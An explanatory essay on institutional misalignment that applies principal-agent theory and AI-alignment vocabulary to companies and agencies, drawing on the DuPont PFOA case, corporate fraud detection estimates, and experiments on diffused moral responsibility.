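# Institutional misalignment: how companies and bureaucracies come to act against the public interest

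## What does it mean to say that a company or an agency is misaligned?

Institutional misalignment is the tendency of companies and government agencies to act against the interests of the public or the people they exist to serve, even when few of the people working in them want this. Economists and scholars of bureaucracy have long written about it under other names. The word "misalignment" comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where it describes a system that doesn't act as its makers or users want. "Institution" here means a company or government agency whose roles and rules outlast the people who work there.

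Organizations full of ordinary, decent people have done things that most of those people would condemn if they read about them in a newspaper. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) describes how Purdue Pharma, the American maker of the painkiller OxyContin, marketed the drug as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings they planned to give doctors. Most people would not hide from a neighbour that a medicine is addictive. Sometimes there are villains in such a case, but no large company is staffed entirely by them, so part of the explanation must lie in how the organization puts its employees' work together.

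### The terms

A **principal** delegates a task to an **agent**, who carries it out. When a homeowner hires a plumber, the homeowner is the principal and the plumber is the agent. Large organizations are long chains of such pairs. Shareholders delegate to a board, the board to managers, and the managers to staff. A tax office answers to a minister, who answers, more or less, to voters. **Alignment** is the degree to which an agent's actions advance the goals or interests of those it exists to serve, so calling an agent aligned means little without specifying whose goals or interests are meant.

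Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper on the goals of AI systems, observe that delegation only helps the principal if the agent has some freedom to use the agent's greater skill or better knowledge. That freedom also lets the agent harm the principal's interests when the two want different things. They split delegation into three steps, any of which can fail: the principal works out what she wants, she conveys it to the agent, and the agent carries it out. The owner of a family business may never have thought through what she wants from it. She may want it to last for her grandchildren but write a bonus scheme that rewards this quarter's sales. Or the manager may understand her perfectly but be bad at selling.

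That bonus scheme relies on a **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants, just as a school uses exam marks to stand for learning. Institutions usually use profit, budgets and target figures as proxies.

An agent pursues a **final goal** for its own sake and an **instrumental goal** because it helps to reach something else. For example, a driver buys petrol to get to her sister's wedding. O'Reilly likens money in business to the fuel in a car, and writes that the trip is not a tour of filling stations. He thinks profit should be instrumental and complains that companies have come to treat it as a final goal.

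An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price, such as the sleep that a nightclub's neighbours lose. An **optimizer** is a process that searches among options and picks those that score high by some criterion. A route planner that ranks roads only by minutes saved will send lorries past a primary school if that is the fastest route, because its ranking doesn't take the school into account.

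Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that "agent" has two meanings. It can mean a party to whom someone delegates, or anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals. For example, if a person walks straight towards a crosswalk, an observer can predict her next move better by supposing that she wants to cross than by studying the motion of her legs. In this second sense, a rock is hardly ever an agent, but a robot often is, and so is a business described as making a product to earn profits. Korinek and Balwit call this definition shallow. It does not imply the stronger claim that an institution has a mind or preferences of its own, which philosophers debate under the name of group agency.

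### Three gaps

With these terms one can separate three complaints that the word "misaligned" tends to run together.

The oldest meaning concerns the gap between what an organization's staff want and what its owners or political masters want. A manager might fly first class at the shareholders' expense, or an inspector might clear the easy files and leave the hard ones. Economists studied this problem well before anyone worried about AI, and Korinek and Balwit cite Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper on the theory of the firm as one of the most influential treatments. In the standard model, the principal (the owner or political master) and the agent (the employee) have fixed and different goals, and the principal cannot fully observe whether the agent has acted in her interest. She must then decide which rewards and penalties to write into the contract.

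Closing that gap does not by itself help anyone outside the contract. Korinek and Balwit draw a useful distinction for AI systems between two kinds of alignment, which differ because of externalities. A system has **direct alignment** when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It has **social alignment** when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

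They illustrate the distinction with a man named Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximize user engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, and political polarization rises steeply. In one version of the story, Mark learns of this and does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system did exactly what its operator wanted. In another version, Mark is dismayed because he cared about polarization all along. This is a failure of direct alignment, since he gave the system too narrow a goal. The users are equally polarized in both versions, but the remedies differ. The dismayed Mark needs a better way to state what he wants. That would not help with the indifferent Mark, who is likely to change course only under outside pressure, such as a law or a tax.

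The distinction also applies to a company, with its owners in the operator's place. Imagine a dye works whose shareholders want only profit, whose managers all share that aim, and whose waste goes into a river that a town downstream drinks from. The company is perfectly aligned with its owners, who are its principals in the usual economic sense, but badly aligned with the town. The water might be cleaner if the managers were lazier or more inclined to ignore instructions. Government agencies can show the same pattern. An office that faithfully carries out a minister's cruel policy is in direct alignment with the minister.

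Measures that narrow the gap between staff and owners can widen the gap between the organization and the public. O'Reilly gives the example of stock options, which companies use to tie the fortunes of executives and board members to those of shareholders. These are also the people expected to restrain the company when it does harm, but the options reward them for a higher share price, even when restraint would lower it. O'Reilly supports this argument with examples but does not measure the effect.

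An organization can be socially aligned and still harm some people. A bakery that makes better bread takes customers from the bakery across the street, and hardly anyone objects. Korinek and Balwit's test is whether society would choose the organization's balance of good and bad effects, which raises the question of whether society has a consistent view. Suppose three residents rank the uses of an empty plot. The first ranks them park, housing, factory; the second ranks them housing, factory, park; and the third ranks them factory, park, housing. By two votes to one, they prefer the park to housing, housing to the factory, and the factory to the park, so their votes produce no overall ranking. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining individual rankings that meets a few mild conditions will sometimes fail to produce a consistent ranking,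 unless it lets one person dictate the result.

People disagree about many things, so Korinek and Balwit base their formal definition of social misalignment only on comparisons where people agree or nearly agree. These include many of the most important ones, such as that it is better to save lives than not. Together they form a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs open, and a system is socially misaligned if its choices contradict that ordering. Applied to institutions, this definition makes the charge of misalignment narrower and firmer than it often sounds. Telling doctors that an addictive drug is not addictive contradicts something on which almost everyone agrees. Building a factory where a third of the town wanted a park does not, so calling the builder misaligned would inflame the dispute without clarifying it.

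The remaining gap is between a system of competing organizations and everyone. Korinek and Balwit describe alignment at widening levels, from the group to the country to the world, and point out that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Two rival corporations may each serve their own workers, shareholders and suppliers well while harming each other. Society usually permits this because customers benefit from the competition. Competition between countries, and especially between armies, may benefit nobody, even though each government is doing what its citizens ask.

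Suppose, for example, that two trawler companies share a fishing ground. Both know that the stock is shrinking, and the owners of both would rather fish for another fifty years than for five. If one company holds back, the other can catch the fish it leaves, so neither does, and in a few years there is nothing to catch. The crews obeyed the owners, and each company's owners chose sensibly given what the other company was doing. Reforming one company would not save the fish, because its rival would take what it left. This kind of competition also exerts **selection pressure**, which means it tends to leave in place the organizations that grow or survive, whatever their members intend.

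### Where the comparison with machines came from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared organizations to machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Near the end of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950 and revised in 1954, he warns against letting a machine decide our conduct unless we have first examined the laws by which it acts. He extends the warning to organizations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods", because he thinks it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood. These "machines of flesh and blood" include bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations, and he writes that none of them will give us the right answers unless we ask the right questions. He compares the danger to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, a talisman that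 grants wishes with terrible consequences.

The idea came back in *The UFAI among us*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. "UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, meaning one whose goals are bad for people. The post, which probably dates from 2013 or earlier, asks the reader to imagine an AI that uses humans as components, then says the reader is probably already part of one, a corporation. Its main example is an Apple employee named Joe, who wants more money for himself. If the staff simply imposed their wishes on the company, Apple would give its money to people like Joe, but it pursues money for Apple instead. The post concludes that corporations acquire goals shaped like human ones, with the company in the place of "me". One commenter replied that money for Apple really means money for Apple's shareholders, who are human beings.

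Other replies criticized the label. The poster conceded choosing "UFAI" more for its emotional impact than for its accuracy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum, found it odd that people who call corporations superintelligences seldom say the same of governments and religions. Wiener, however, had put bureaus first on his list. Yudkowsky also complained that the comparison drew effort away from a neglected catastrophic risk.

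Another comment under the post quotes the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who was already describing a world arranged for "non-human entities with non-human goals". Stross gave the idea its best-known form in *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, in December 2017. He said that artificial intelligence arrived between 1553 and 1844, as the "very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". In 1844, the British Joint Stock Companies Act let people register a company for a fee, where they had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

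Stross borrowed the paperclip maximizer from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which pursues it to everyone's ruin. Stross argued that companies have many overt goals, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, but share an implicit goal of generating revenue. A company that fails to do this goes bankrupt or is bought by a larger one. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing their overt goals, but he added that they sometimes try to manipulate their surroundings so that they receive money whether or not they meet those goals.

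Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, published a similar thought in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News, eleven days before Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk and grouped the two men together. Chiang (2017) applied the comparison to the people who were warning about AI. The extract in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future AI* (2022) begins with Elon Musk telling American state governors that AI threatens civilization, and with his example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries. Chiang answered that every technology start-up aspires to single-minded growth, without regard for the consequences. When the industry's leaders imagine superintelligence, he wrote, they have created "a devil in their own image", as quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human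 civilization* (2017).

The blogger Scott Alexander disliked the essay but accepted its comparison of corporations to future AIs. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, January 2018), he placed both in a larger class of non-human optimizers, in which evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability.

### Two opposite conclusions

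People who accept the comparison have drawn opposite lessons from it. Some conclude that corporations are the real danger. They reason that powerful, single-minded, inhuman agents already exist and are already doing harm, so anyone who fears such agents should control companies far more tightly, or break them up, before worrying about software that may never exist. According to Slate Star Codex, Chiang's essay also circulated under a title that states this view bluntly: "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism".

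Others find the same premise reassuring. Corporations can do what no individual can, and their goals differ from humanity's, yet wealth also rose enormously over the centuries in which they spread, and laws, courts and competitors have kept them more or less under control. If living with misaligned superintelligence is like this, they argue, AI should be about as manageable as corporations have been. This argument depends heavily on how capable a corporation is compared with a superintelligent machine, a question that Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, addresses.

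## When does harming the public pay for a company?

In the simplest explanation of corporate harm, managers know that an action will hurt outsiders, work out that it will still raise profits, and go ahead. This requires no confusion or bad communication inside the company. The managers treat the choice as an ordinary investment decision with one unusual cost, the compensation or fines the company may have to pay later.

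### The polluter's sum

Suppose a firm can save an amount S today by not treating its waste. There is a chance p that a court or regulator will eventually hold it liable, in which case it pays L after t years. A payment far in the future costs the firm less than the same payment now, because the money can earn a return in the meantime. If r is that yearly return, or **discount rate**, then paying L in t years costs L / (1 + r)^t in today's money. A firm that cares only about profit will cause the harm if

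S > p × L / (1 + r)^t

The harm itself does not appear in this rule. It matters to the firm only so far as it raises p or L.

Suppose a firm can save $20 million by dumping waste that does $100 million of harm to the public now. If a court holds the firm liable, it must pay for all of the harm, but only after 15 years, because the illnesses take years to appear and the lawsuits take years more. At a discount rate of 10%, the firm could set aside about $24 million today to cover that payment. Dumping the waste leaves society $80 million worse off, but the firm expects to profit as long as the chance of liability is below about 84%.

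In this example, liability fails to deter the firm mainly because payment is delayed. If the firm had to pay at once, a 20% chance of liability would be enough to deter it. If it could delay payment for 17 years, polluting would be profitable even if liability were certain. Courts could cancel this advantage by adding interest at the rate r from the day of the harm, since the debt would then grow as fast as discounting shrinks it. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reports that most American states cap such interest by statute, and that most state courts are reluctant to use it as a deterrent.

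Bankruptcy weakens the deterrent further. A company cannot pay more than it has, and limited liability means that its victims cannot normally pursue the shareholders for the rest. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose the firm in the example is worth only $30 million when the court orders it to pay $100 million. L is then $30 million, which is worth about $7 million today, and dumping the waste pays even if liability is certain. Additional harm costs the owners nothing, because they would lose no more from damages of $500 million than from damages of $100 million. The owners can also reduce the amount available to victims by paying out large dividends before the case is decided.

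### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont was one of the largest and most respected American chemical companies, with a reputation for thinking long term. Shapira and Zingales chose to study it partly because it was rich enough to pay damages for a great deal of harm. Standard theories of deterrence would rank it among the companies least likely to cause such harm.

From 1951 to 2013 DuPont used PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. The plant released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, from which it leached into drinking wells. In the 1990s the Tennants, a farming family, lost their cattle after the animals drank from a creek near one of these landfills. The family sued, and DuPont had to hand over thousands of internal documents in their case and those that followed. Shapira and Zingales used these documents to reconstruct what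 the company knew and when.

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical doesn't break down naturally and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant employees who had worked with PFOA, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to draw firm conclusions, but DuPont's own guidelines had treated a defect rate of 20% as alarming. The company moved its female workers out of the unit and didn't tell the authorities or the neighbours.

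In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from their own homes and from public fountains. The samples contained PFOA. That May the heads of nine business units met with the chief toxicologist and other legal and scientific staff at headquarters to decide what to do. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it and install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they feared that stopping would hurt a very profitable business. DuPont kept using PFOA, did not install the incinerator, and more than doubled production.

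Shapira and Zingales estimate the cost of each option in 1984 dollars. Managers at the time thought replacing PFOA would endanger $100–200 million of profit a year, or about $1.1 billion in present value through 2013. The harm to health came to at least $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaving out environmental damage and patients' suffering. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in present value.

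The comparison between the incinerator's cost and the harm is the most persuasive part of the article, because it doesn't depend on what Teflon was worth. DuPont could have built the incinerator and kept its product and its profits. Nobody knows exactly how much harm the incinerator would have prevented, but on these figures it was worth building if it prevented even about 5% of it.

Spending about $19 million to prevent the harm may still have been a bad investment for DuPont. The company's largest payments were a class action settlement in 2005, which cost $107 million plus medical monitoring and research worth about $350 million, and a $670 million settlement of some 3,500 lawsuits in 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these and some smaller payments at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, to get a 1984 value of about $100 million. (They also describe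 this as the 1984 value of a $1 billion sanction in 2017, but a single payment that late would have been worth only about $46 million.) Avoiding a possible $100 million loss was worth $19 million only if the chance of the loss was above 19%. If the chance was lower, a manager who cared only about shareholders' money would have declined to spend the $19 million, as DuPont did.

The threshold depends heavily on the interest rates of the time. At 5%, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, although the incinerator's running costs would also have been higher in 1984 terms. The calculation leaves out any loss of reputation and includes payments only up to 2017. Shapira and Zingales think that later payments would change the result little, because the longer delay further reduces their 1984 value.

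Shapira and Zingales point to four strokes of luck in the case against DuPont, which suggest that the chance of liability was below 19%. The Tennants found Robert Bilott through a family connection, and he normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's staff wrote frank e-mails before they understood that courts could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And Bilott's team spent $70 million of settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which gave an independent panel of scientists the evidence to link PFOA to six diseases. Shapira and Zingales note that four independent events with a 50% chance each occur together only about 6% of the time.

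That arithmetic proves less than it seems to, because it gives the odds of only one route to liability, and a company can be found out in many ways. Almost any true story also looks unlikely if one multiplies enough of its details together. Their other evidence is better. In 1991 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had previously withheld. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. So an executive in 1984 had good reason to think that companies usually got away with withholding such reports.

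Nobody has found a document in which DuPont's executives made this calculation. Shapira and Zingales say the files contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. The memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, though it left out key facts. The article quotes insiders calling PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but it dates the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another, so the phrase is weak evidence of what the people at the meeting expected to pay. The documents do establish that the executives knew PFOA was toxic, persistent and in the neighbours' water, had a cheap way to reduce the emissions, and declined to use it.

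### Why nothing stopped it

Lawsuits, regulators and the fear of a bad reputation should each deter a company from doing this, so it is surprising that all three failed for decades. Shapira and Zingales argue that they failed mostly because, for about fifty years, almost nobody outside DuPont and 3M knew about the chemical.

People cannot sue over a substance they have never heard of, and DuPont worked to keep the public from learning about PFOA. One of its lawyers ran workshops on what employees should not write down, and in 1994 executives received numbered copies of a memo on PFOA's effects, which they had to return for shredding. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study exposure, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Victims who do find out often agree not to tell others, because a company will pay them more for their silence. Because of this secrecy,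 33 years passed between the meeting and the largest settlement, and the delay reduced the penalty's deterrent effect by roughly a factor of ten.

The regulators knew little more than the victims. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had lobbied over, exempted chemicals already in use unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice that evidence could come only from the manufacturers. Companies therefore had a reason not to look for evidence, since reporting it could lose them a profitable product. DuPont reported PFOA under several different names, which made it harder for officials to connect the reports. The company's own safety guideline for PFOA was one part per billion. When tests near the plant found more than that, DuPont replaced the guideline with one of 150 parts per billion. The official who signed West Virginia's first agreement with DuPont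 later joined the consultancy that DuPont had hired to carry it out.

Concern for its reputation restrains a company only if people learn what happened, believe it, and care enough to take their business elsewhere. DuPont was a major employer and advertiser in the region around the plant. Victims said that local journalists refused to cover the story, and the Tennants' fellow churchgoers shunned them. National newspapers took an interest only when the lawsuits produced documents they could safely quote.

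Serious coverage began in 2003, too late to embarrass the people responsible. Of the 29 directors on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by then, and Shapira and Zingales found no article that connected any of the other ten with the scandal. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, went on to chair the boards of Bank of America and Shell, which cited his commitment to sustainability. Studies of corporate scandals also find that companies lose little reputation when they harm third parties, compared with when they cheat their own customers or investors. Someone in Ohio who buys a frying pan will notice if the coating peels, but can't tell from the pan whether the water in West Virginia is polluted.

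This is also why the obvious remedy, a larger fine, may not deter companies as much as expected. It raises L, but it also gives the company more reason to hide evidence, which lowers p and lengthens t. Shapira and Zingales would rather pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty and make delay expensive. They calculate that if DuPont had paid ten years sooner, the 1984 value of its payments would have risen from $100 million to $255 million, and polluting would have made financial sense only if the chance of liability was below 7.4%. All of this comes from one case, so it helps explain how harming the public can be profitable but can't establish how often it is.

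### Profit within the rules

The Chicago economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of profit as a company's proper goal in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders, most of whom want to make as much money as possible while obeying the law and ordinary ethical custom. An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is, in Friedman's view, spending other people's money, because shareholders get lower returns, customers pay higher prices or employees earn lower wages. The executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it. Friedman argued that in a democracy this is a job for elected governments, which have to answer to voters and courts. He objected that executives answer to neither in this role and are probably not very good at deciding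 what the public needs.

If a company always has to pay at once for the full harm it does, then p is 1, t is 0 and L equals the harm. A profit-seeking firm will then pollute only where the saving is greater than the damage, even if its managers aren't kind. Many economists seem to think the real world is fairly close to this. In a 2022 survey that Shapira and Zingales cite, 47% of leading financial economists said no when asked whether profit maximization creates significant negative externalities, and 30% said yes.

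But the same companies influence both the rules and the information governments use to enforce them. DuPont helped to shape the law on toxic chemicals and then held nearly all the evidence about its own chemicals. A defender of Friedman can fairly reply that he demanded competition "without deception or fraud", and that DuPont did not meet that standard. In 2005 it paid the EPA $16.5 million to settle a case over information it had failed to disclose.

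The reply saves the doctrine but makes it less useful. When concealment is profitable and hard to detect, managers earn more by concealing and have only their consciences to restrain them. Friedman's division of labour between business and government was supposed to avoid this situation. Some of the most effective concealment also involves no deception. The executives told no lie when they declined to fund the 1991 study, but their decision left the government with less evidence on which to base regulation.

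Some shareholders might have accepted a lower profit to spare the neighbours. But Shapira and Zingales doubt that a shareholder vote in 1984 would have gone that way, because one large shareholder had a great deal to lose and the executives would probably not have told the others what they were voting on.

### How much fraud goes undetected

How well Friedman's proviso about fraud works depends on the chance of catching fraud, which is hard to measure because undetected fraud leaves no record. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this chance from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. When Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies. They all had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the books carefully, and journalists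 and short sellers (investors who bet on a share price falling) were looking for similar frauds.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud they had committed. Suppose ten companies in every hundred are cheating, whoever audits them. If investigators expose ten in every hundred former Andersen clients but only three in every hundred other companies, the normal rate of detection must be about three in ten.

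Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They estimated that the detection rate was 29% for securities fraud exposed by auditors, 34% for corrections to published accounts, 47% for all securities fraud and 52% for cases that led to enforcement by the federal regulator. Their best estimate, which combines the 29% and 34% measures, is that one fraud in three comes to light (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). About 3.4% of large companies a year were committing securities fraud that later came to light, so they estimate that about 10% were committing it in total (interval 7% to 14%).

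They tested the assumption about Andersen's clients. On eight measures of misconduct or its warning signs, the clients looked no worse than other companies before the collapse, and the gap in detection had disappeared by 2004–2006, after the panic passed. The assumption of perfect scrutiny is surely false, but any fraud that investigators missed among former Andersen clients would make the true detection rate even lower than one in three. The estimate could also be too low, because frightened new auditors may have demanded that former Andersen clients correct errors they would have let pass at other companies.

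The best estimate also relies on 168 corrections to accounts, compared with only 21 frauds that auditors exposed. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that a correction is not necessarily fraud. Using the 47% rate for securities fraud instead would put the share of fraudulent companies at about 7%. Even the securities fraud is only alleged, because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved intent.

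An earlier draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) gave different estimates, with one fraud in four detected and one large company in seven committing fraud. The article *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates of a similar size from other methods, with between 10% and 22% of companies misreporting each year. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud costs 1.6% of the value of American public companies' shares, or $830 billion in 2021, but they calculated the 2021 figure by applying rates from around 1998–2005 to a much larger stock market.

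Most of this fraud deceives investors and mainly harms the company's own shareholders rather than people living downstream, so it gives only indirect evidence of p for polluters. But an outside auditor checks a public company's accounts every year, and investors can lose money if those accounts are wrong. No outsider was checking the water around DuPont's plant for PFOA in 1984, so pollution of that kind is probably no easier to catch. If the chance of liability were also about one in three, the firm in the earlier example would treat its waste if it had to pay at once, but dump it if it could wait 15 years to pay.

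## Can an organization act worse than the people in it?

DuPont's executives knew that PFOA was in their neighbours' water, and they carried on. But a lot of institutional harm happens without anyone knowingly making a decision like that. The people who see the danger can't stop it, and word of it hasn't reached anyone who could. Everyone else's job seems unrelated to it. The organization may then do things that none of its members would do if the whole decision were theirs.

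An organization acts worse than the people in it when it does something worse than nearly every member would choose if she decided alone and knew everything that anyone in the organization knows. Nobody can run this comparison on a real company, partly because the people who join a company and rise in it differ from those who don't. Economists have tested parts of it on volunteers. Two studies from 2026 use AI models instead, which have the advantage that researchers can copy them.

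### Nobody holds the whole problem

One person can't do everything, so a manager splits the work. A company might make a toy train whose carriages couple with small magnets. The designer specifies an expensive glue to hold the magnets in, because a child who swallows two of them may need surgery. The buyer has orders to cut the cost of materials by 5%, and he finds a cheaper glue that looks just as strong on the supplier's data sheet. The test laboratory drops the train from the height in the safety standard, and nothing comes off. The shipping clerk books containers that get hot enough in summer to weaken the new glue. When parents complain about loose magnets, customer service promptly refunds them and files the complaints under "broken on arrival".

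Everyone here did the job well, and most of them would have stopped the trains if they had known what their colleagues knew. The manager had divided one aim, a good toy at a fair price, into several smaller tasks, each with a target. Costs and delivery dates were easy to express as targets, but the designer's reason for choosing the glue wasn't, so nobody else learned it. The buyer saw only a line in a parts list. An organization can neglect a concern that every employee shares if it isn't part of anyone's task.

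Ignorance of this kind is accidental, unlike the ignorance DuPont produced with its numbered memos. But the two can combine, since a manager who wants something shady done has good reason to divide the work among employees in pieces small enough to look harmless.

### Nobody feels decisive

Someone who does see the whole problem may still go along with it because refusing seems pointless. Andrew Fastow, the Enron chief financial officer who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as an example of the "replacement logic", in which people excuse their actions by saying that others would do the same anyway. The paper also discusses firing squads, in which several people shoot at once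 and often one of them unknowingly has a blank cartridge, so each can believe that the prisoner would have died without him.

The German economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech had measured this earlier in *Morals and Markets* (2013), where volunteers could either take €10 and let a healthy young mouse die or give up the money and save it. The volunteers first watched a video of mice being gassed, and their choices decided whether real mice lived. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved many of them.

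Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the money. Another 72 people traded in pairs. The experimenters told each seller that the mouse's life was entrusted to him, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Buyer and seller bargained for ten rounds over how to split €20, and any deal killed the mouse. This time 72% of the sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers, the share was about 76%.

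A University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), gives the economists' explanation. Traders can share the guilt with each other, they see other people breaking the same rule, and in a big market they can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal if they don't. When Falk and Szech repeated the comparison with goods that had no moral importance, the market made little difference, so bargaining doesn't just make people accept lower prices for everything.

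The design was flawed, however, because the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. Student volunteers in Zurich could either share up to 20 Swiss francs with a partner or have the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. In the market version, the partners bargained over the split. In the other version, one partner decided and the other received a share. Some groups did this once and some did it ten times. The table gives the proportion of people willing to forgo the donation for 10 francs or less.

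| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 41% | 69% |
| Market | 42% | 75% |

With the number of rounds held equal, the market made no significant difference, but repetition did. Part of the rise with repetition reflects the measure used rather than moral decay, because the ten-round figures use each person's lowest price in any round, so one lapse in ten is enough to count. But there is still a rise if one uses each person's median price, which gives 57% in both versions.

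About 40% of the people who decided ten times without bargaining named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to give up the donation than people who decided once. Among the others, whose prices varied, 89% would give up the donation for 10 francs or less in their least generous round, but 42% would in their most generous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who have behaved well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another, though they didn't design the experiment to test this.

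They caution that markets may still erode morals in ways that neither experiment captured. Their result removes the best-known laboratory evidence for the claim, but it gives little reassurance about workplaces, because employees face the same temptation week after week and a single lapse is enough to cause some kinds of harm.

#### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues' group experiment doesn't have this flaw, since everyone in it decided once. As before, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse. Another 128 people sat in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Each member could take €10 or refuse it, and anyone who took the money kept it whatever the others did. If even one person took it, all eight mice died.

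A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups than alone. People who thought it more likely that all seven others would refuse were less likely to take it themselves, as one would expect if they cared whether their own choice mattered.

Some arithmetic makes the temptation clearer. Let s be the chance that any other member takes the money. A person's refusal saves the mice only if all seven others refuse too, which has the probability

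(1 − s)^7

If s is 46%, as among people who decided alone in the 2013 experiment, this comes to about 1.3%. Refusing €10 then saves a tenth of a mouse on average (8 × 0.013), whereas refusing it when deciding alone saves a whole mouse. If s were only 10%, refusing in the group would save almost four mice on average. A person who cares about the number of mice saved has more reason to refuse in the group than alone if s is below about 26%, and less if it is above. Members of a group can therefore come to behave badly because they have a low opinion of one another, even if that opinion is wrong at first.

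All the mice in the group condition died, but this is almost no evidence that people behaved worse in groups. If 46% of people took the money in groups, exactly as they did alone, the chance that all eight members of a group would refuse is only about 0.7%. With 16 groups, the chance that every mouse would die is then roughly 89%.

The bad outcome here is mostly due to the rule, under which one willing person is enough to have the mice killed. Votes can also produce outcomes that most members reject, but this rule doesn't even require a majority. Falk and colleagues compare it to bribery, where a citizen who wants an illegal permit has to find only one corrupt official. If the mice died only when all eight people agreed, the same group would kill them about 0.2% of the time. An organization can therefore also act much better than the people in it if it gives its scrupulous members a veto,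 as when safety officers have the power to stop a production line.

In a second experiment, participants chose between taking €10 for themselves and having €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. Again, people in groups were more likely to take the money than people deciding alone. When they made the choice a second time, people who decided alone were on average as generous as before, but people in groups became more selfish. When group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, hardly anyone donated after learning that someone had already taken the money. A new employee who finds that her colleagues have been cutting corners for years is in much the same position.

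#### Hiring someone to be selfish

A boss can also avoid an unpleasant decision by delegating it. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either chose how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to choose for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

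The principal never has to ask for anything selfish, because she can keep the agent whose decisions leave her with more money and replace the one who gives too much away. The agent can tell himself that he is serving his client. Each has an excuse that they wouldn't have alone. The stakes in these experiments were small sums for strangers, so we can't infer from them how far a salaried manager would go. They do suggest that, besides wanting an agent's skill, a principal may hire him to do what she wants done but would rather not do herself.

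### Bad news stops on the way up

A chief executive who would act on a warning may never hear it. The person who notices a problem is usually near the bottom of the organization, and reporting it may be risky for her because it creates work for her boss, may reflect badly on her team, and could turn out to be a mistake. If she reports it, her boss decides whether to mention it in a monthly summary, and his boss decides whether to include it in a quarterly one. "The valve will fail" becomes "there are some concerns about the valve", then "maintenance is reviewing the valves", and is then left out of the reports entirely.

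A chain of managers can lose most serious warnings even if each manager holds back only a few. If each of five managers passes on 80% of the serious warnings they receive, only about a third reach the top (0.8^5 = 0.33). The board can then honestly say that it rarely hears of serious problems, and may conclude that the organization has few.

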